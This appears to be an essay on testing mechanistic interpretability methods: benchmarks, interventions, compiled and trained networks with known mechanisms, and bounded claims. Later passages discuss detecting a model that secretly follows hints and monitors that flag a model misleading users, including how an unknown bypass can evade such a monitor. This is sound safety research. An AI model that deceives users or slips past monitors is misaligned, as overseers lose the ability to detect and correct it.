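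A model can also use a concept at one position while a benchmark tests for it at another. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts asking for the capital of the country that contains a given city. From layer 12 onwards, the country could be read from the last token's activation with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy. But at layers up to 20, replacing that entire activation with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect on the answer.

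Replacing only the directions for the country at the city's token changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent when the whole activation was replaced. The model was therefore using the country information, but a benchmark that checked only the last token would have given high scores to methods that found an unused copy of it.

The risk of a shortcut may depend on the type of intermediate concept. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* describes a test set that excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models scored 80 per cent at combining facts when the intermediate concept was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year. There is therefore more reason to suspect a shortcut when a model correctly answers an unfiltered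 question whose intermediate concept is a year.

Adding an intervention to these benchmarks helps. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the expected concept changed Claude's output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of two older lenses. In a similar check on 30 questions, removing R-lens directions usually reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions.

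A method scores worse on these checks if its directions have no effect, but the checks don't establish how large the effect should be, because nobody has independently measured how much of each answer depends on the concept. A direction might also do more damage because it disturbs other concepts.

### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose mechanism they built themselves, so they know the right answer in advance. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, compiles short programs into transformer weights. The program specifies each intermediate variable and which part of the network computes it, so if a method fails to find a variable that the program uses, the method is at fault. However, most compiled networks lack the interactions between components that trained networks have.

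InterpBench, from 2024, instead uses small transformers trained to respond to interchange interventions as a known algorithm would. The training produces more realistic weights, and it discourages bypass paths by penalising any effect from parts outside the intended circuit. The networks may still depart from the algorithm under interventions that the training didn't cover, and language models trained only on text may organise their computation differently.

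The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, also covers ordinary language models. One part scores how well a method finds the components that produce a behaviour. The other tests whether a method can find a given variable, such as the carried digit in addition. It does this by intervening on the proposed location and comparing the output with the variable's predicted effect, so a probe that finds an unused copy of the variable should score badly. But in an ordinary model, a low score could mean either that the method missed the variable or that the model doesn't use it. A high score can also be misleading when the method learns a flexible map, because the map can do some of the computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed.

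Known mechanisms also help researchers check their experiments. Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on a task that required an intermediate value the model never wrote out. A clamping test correctly showed that all five used the value, and it gave no false positives in control networks that didn't need it. Another test, designed to detect whether a model had computed a value, also gave positive results at positions where the value was present but unused. Without knowing the mechanism, a researcher could have mistaken those results for evidence of use. The clamping test might still miss a much weaker signal in a large language model.

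### Is full sufficiency too much to ask?

The evidence so far suggests that no short list of concepts will ever account for everything a large model does. Even the 26-head circuit for a simple name task left out computation that explained some of GPT-2's mistakes, and feature-based explanations depend on large error terms. If researchers could publish only fully sufficient explanations, they would publish almost nothing about large models.

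A pragmatic version of the objection is that usefulness matters more than completeness. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability research by how well it does on practical test tasks, chosen because progress on them should serve a larger goal. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda applies a similar standard to the J-lens, calling it clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. An engineer who wants ideas about why a model misbehaved can use an incomplete list of concepts and check each idea by other means.

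An interpretability method's usefulness also needs to be tested. A reader of Nanda's review tried the J-lens as a detector on a model that secretly followed hints. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts, and the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. Without that comparison, the lens's score couldn't show whether it added anything to reading the text.

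The pragmatic objection succeeds for claims about influence and steering, which never needed full sufficiency. It is less successful when developers treat the lack of an alert from a monitor as evidence that a problem is absent, because an unknown bypass then becomes a practical problem. Joshi and colleagues make the related point that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if the evidence rules out mechanisms that would pass the test and fail at the goal. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

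Researchers can meet both objections by making bounded claims, which specify the behaviour, the inputs, the interventions and the part of the effect that the variable does not account for. For the network with $S = 3Z + U$, such a claim could read: "On the spider and honey prompts, patching Z from one run into the other always switches the answer between '8' and '6'. It moves the score by 6 of the 8 points that separate the two runs, and the remaining 2 points bypass Z." A reader can then see that patching Z is enough to change the answer on these prompts but not to fully control the score.

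A claim about a monitor can also be bounded. Suppose testers collect 300 independent cases in which a model misleads the user, and the monitor flags all of them. If it missed 1 per cent of such cases, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of flagging all 300, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The testers can therefore say with about 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of cases like these. They don't need a complete account of the model to make this claim, but it applies only to the kinds of case they sampled. If every case came from prompts that activate both Z and U, the bound does not cover prompts that activate U alone.
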